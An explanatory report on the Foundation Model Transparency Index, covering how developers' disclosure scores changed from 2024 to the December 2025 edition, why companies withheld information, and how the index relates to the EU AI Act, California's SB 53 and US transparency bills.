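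Scores in the broader data subdomain rose from 20% to 34%, but very unevenly. BigCode earned all ten points, AI21 Labs and IBM earned six each, and six developers earned two or fewer. Google fell from two points for PaLM 2, which it earned for disclosing how it curated and augmented the data, to none for Gemini.

### Why companies withheld information

One reason companies gave for not disclosing information was legal exposure, which applies most clearly to training data. A dataset may contain copyrighted work, private information or illegal material such as child sexual abuse images, and publishing it would let potential plaintiffs search it. Another reason was trade secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the published report on GPT-4, lists the size of the training data as "Not disclosed" and refers to the "competitive" landscape. Companies also cited the need for internal sign-off,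 and in some cases they did not have the information.

Legal risk plausibly explains why developers withheld information about data, since copyright suits were already under way. But it did not always prevent disclosure. Compute improved more than any other subdomain, even though the team had considered it one of the hardest areas, partly because figures on energy and emissions could also expose a company to liability. The need for internal sign-off is more likely to explain a delay than a refusal, and developers had from February to April to obtain it.

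In some cases, developers can reasonably leave information undisclosed because they don't have it. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2023 that methods for identifying who created the text and images in a web-sized dataset were still immature. Open developers also cannot easily count their users. But a company that runs its model on its own servers and bills its customers usually knows roughly which countries they are in. None of the eight closed developers published even a rough breakdown by country.

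## Use in policy and the lower scores of 2025

In the May 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to act where opacity was sustained, meaning that it persisted across both editions, or systemic, meaning that most or all developers shared it. Their main example was a legal duty to disclose training data, because a company that fears a copyright suit has little reason to describe its data voluntarily, however often researchers ask. With such a duty, developers could still be sued, but they would all be equally exposed, so a company would no longer lose ground to its rivals by being open.

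The researchers also wanted precise rules. The six laws, bills and voluntary codes that Bommasani and colleagues had examined for their proposal on standard reports left out 57 of the 100 indicators altogether. None covered data labor, and three did not address how developers build their models. Five called for a description of the model's limitations, which a developer can satisfy with a paragraph of general statements. The researchers suggested that regulators hire people to go through disclosures with companies, as the team had done while scoring.

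Another option was for the US government to use its buying power to make disclosure a condition of its contracts. Companies could turn the contracts down, so this would avoid the free-speech objections that Americans raise against compulsory disclosure. Customers seem to have some influence, since some developers said they took part in the index because customers had asked about transparency. But others said they tell their customers more than they tell the public, so a government could learn a lot through its contracts while everyone else learned nothing, unless the contracts also required publication.

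### Did the index shape the laws?

Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the 2023 edition "was incorporated into" the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and into a bill in the US Congress. They did not say this about the May 2024 edition, which they credit mainly with changing how companies prepare their disclosures.

The American bill gives the claim little support. Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2023, two months after the first edition of the index and five months before the second. The bill does not mention the index, and its findings cite copyright suits against GitHub and Stability AI. By the team's count, the bill overlaps with 20 of the indicators, including data sources and compute, but it would only have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection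 regulator, to consider requiring such information. The overlap is also weak evidence of influence, because the indicators came from published research and public concerns that were also available to congressional staff. The researchers may have influenced the sponsors in conversation, which would leave no trace in the text. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

The timing casts doubt on the claim that the index shaped the EU's AI Act. In June 2023, four months before the first edition, the European Parliament called for a public summary of copyrighted training data and for information on computing power and training time. The first edition could still have affected details before negotiators reached a deal in December. The second edition came out in May 2024, too late to affect the final text, which Parliament had approved in March.

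The index has a firmer link to the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Bommasani was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the code. The law also shaped the index, as the team aligned its 2025 indicators on training data with the EU AI Office's template for public summaries.

In March 2026, Beyer introduced another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, with Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs. The index appears neither in the bill's list of required information nor in the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The bill would require a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data sources, a phrase that also appears in the EU AI Act, so the influence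 of European law is easier to see than any influence from the index.

The new bill would make the FTC require the listed information rather than just consider doing so, but it is narrower than the old one in most other ways. It drops the items on how workers labeled the data and on helping copyright owners enforce their rights. It exempts fully open-source models and raises the threshold for coverage from 30,000 monthly users to 10 million, though it also covers models that could pose significant risks or that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill followed a White House plan to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Companies had asked for a single federal transparency rule in place of several state ones.

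### What the laws require where disclosure was weakest

California passed one of those state laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law mainly concerns catastrophic risks and applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, over a hundred times the figure Writer reported for Palmyra-X. Developers of such models must publish basic facts about each new one, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

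The EU AI Act covers far more developers and topics, but most of the information it requires goes to regulators and business customers. The table compares the two laws with some areas where developers disclosed little in May 2024.

| Area | Average score, May 2024 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | 7% | no public access | none |
| Impact of use | 15% | no public figures on use | intended uses only |
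| Model mitigations | 31% | documents for regulators, for the most capable models | public framework and risk summaries, from large developers |
| Training data | 34% | public summary | none |
| Data labor | 50% | none | none |
| Compute and energy | 51% (compute subdomain) | documents for regulators | none |

Neither law would require developers to publish which industries rely on a model, how many people it affects or where they live, and no developer disclosed any of this in 2024. Neither law covers the pay and conditions of data workers either. The law goes further on training data, because a separate California statute, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of their datasets.

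The EU's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and penalties for breaking them followed a year later. Klyman and colleagues expected the public summaries to raise scores on training data from the 2026 edition onward. The Code of Practice encourages companies to consider publishing what they document for regulators, but it cannot require it.

### The scores of December 2025

The third edition came out in December 2025. Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies, whose mean was 40.69, compared with 57.93 in May 2024.

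| Developer | Flagship model in 2025 | Who wrote the report | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | company | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | company | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | company | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | researchers | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | company | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | company | 41 | 39 | −2 |
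| OpenAI | o3 | company | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | researchers | – | 32 | – |
| Meta | Llama 4 | company | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | researchers | – | 26 | – |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | researchers | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | researchers | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | Grok 3 | researchers | – | 14 | – |

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score came from a change in which developers were scored. The five developers missing from the 2025 edition, including BigCode and Aleph Alpha, had averaged 62.6 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell about six points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

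The team also changed how it gathered information. Only seven of the 23 companies it contacted (30%) agreed to write reports, compared with 74% in 2024. For the other six companies in the table, the team compiled reports from public documents, with an AI agent searching for material it had missed. These six averaged 25 points, while the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54. A company can include unpublished facts in its own report, and on 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned points.

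But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Klyman and colleagues checked this with six indicators of information that is public by nature, such as open weights and change logs. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, while the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests both explanations are partly right.

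Among the nine returning companies, only Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports. The average score of the other seven fell from 56.0 to 54.1. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the remaining five lost a combined 60.

Even these comparisons are imperfect, because a point often meant different things in the two years. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team reworked the rest. Many became harder to meet. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", while in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, since developers had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and a developer that lacked a figure could earn the point by saying so and naming the company that held it.

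The new rules make some high scores hard to interpret. IBM earned 80% and Writer 100% of the points on usage data, although no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. IBM and Writer said they lacked key information from the businesses that run their models, an answer that could earn points under the new rules.

### Signs of a real retreat

The clearest evidence that companies became less open is that some no longer answered questions in 2025 that they had answered in 2024.

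| Developer | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens (units of text) of training data | nothing on data size |
| AI21 Labs | 6 × 10^23 operations, 570 to 760 MWh, 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide | none of the three |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its compute provider | no provider |
| Meta | 16,000 A100 chips | chip type and total chip-hours, but no number of chips |
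| Mistral | open weights | closed weights |

AI21 Labs had clearly been able to measure its energy use and emissions, but when the researchers asked about environmental effects in 2025, it pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programs. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although its Llama 2 report had earned it several points earlier. OpenAI had described in some detail how it enforced its usage policy for GPT-4, but its o3 document contained much less about enforcement.

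These cases involve newer models, and a company may guard its latest product more closely than an old one. The public still loses transparency, since people mostly use the newer models. Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret, because the company lost points for a closed model and stopped writing its own report at the same time.

IBM shows that a company can still answer almost everything. It earned all 34 upstream points and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. But it put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, which is small by the standards of the leading laboratories. As with StarCoder in 2024, the developer of the top-scoring model had less to lose by describing it. Companies were most secretive about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it. Klyman and colleagues had supplied sample answers,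 and they noted that almost all of IBM's answers followed the same format.

In July 2026, the December 2025 edition was still the latest on Bommasani and colleagues' website for the index.

### Does disclosure make companies accountable?

Some critics think such indexes can do harm. Bommasani and colleagues themselves cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who accused large technology companies of "transparency-washing", or talking about openness to distract from their power and conduct. Companies can also use good scores as advertising, as WordPress and Apple did when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, rated companies on privacy and free speech.

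Bommasani and colleagues reply that transparency is "not a panacea" and helps when independent auditors, outside experts and the people affected can use it. This reply concedes much of the objection, because an index can supply information but not people with the power to act on it. Klyman and colleagues credit the 2024 edition with new disclosures and new internal procedures for making them, but not with better pay for data workers or lower emissions. The face recognition audit that the team took as a precedent had a more direct effect, perhaps because it measured the harm itself and so gave companies a specific fault to fix.

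Disclosure is more useful when a company has made a promise that outsiders want to check. Under the Biden administration, 16 companies made voluntary commitments that included protecting their models' weights from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. The 2025 index included an indicator on the subject, and eight of the 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time. Outsiders could then compare a company's promise with its own account of its security, though they still could not inspect the security itself.

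In 2026 the debate turned partly to who should receive the information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to start with who will read a disclosure and what decisions it could inform. (Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose disclosure recommendations the article discusses, and which is a client of Allison-Hope.) Their example is Anthropic's report of September 2026 on misuse of its models, which governments, security teams and rival developers can use to stop similar threats. The index counts only public information, so it has no good way to credit disclosures made only to the people who need them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2024. But when disclosure is confidential, journalists and researchers cannot check whether a regulator acted on what it learned.

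Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that disclosure should be compulsory, starting with computing power, which companies already track. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September 2026 that the company wants to be "extremely transparent", though in 2025 it earned none of the nine compute points for o3.

Google gave the index team the most detailed argument against publishing such figures. It said that rivals and attackers could combine the number of operations with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out how Google builds its models. This is a reasonable objection to publishing all four, but a much weaker objection to a rule that requires publishing only the number of operations.
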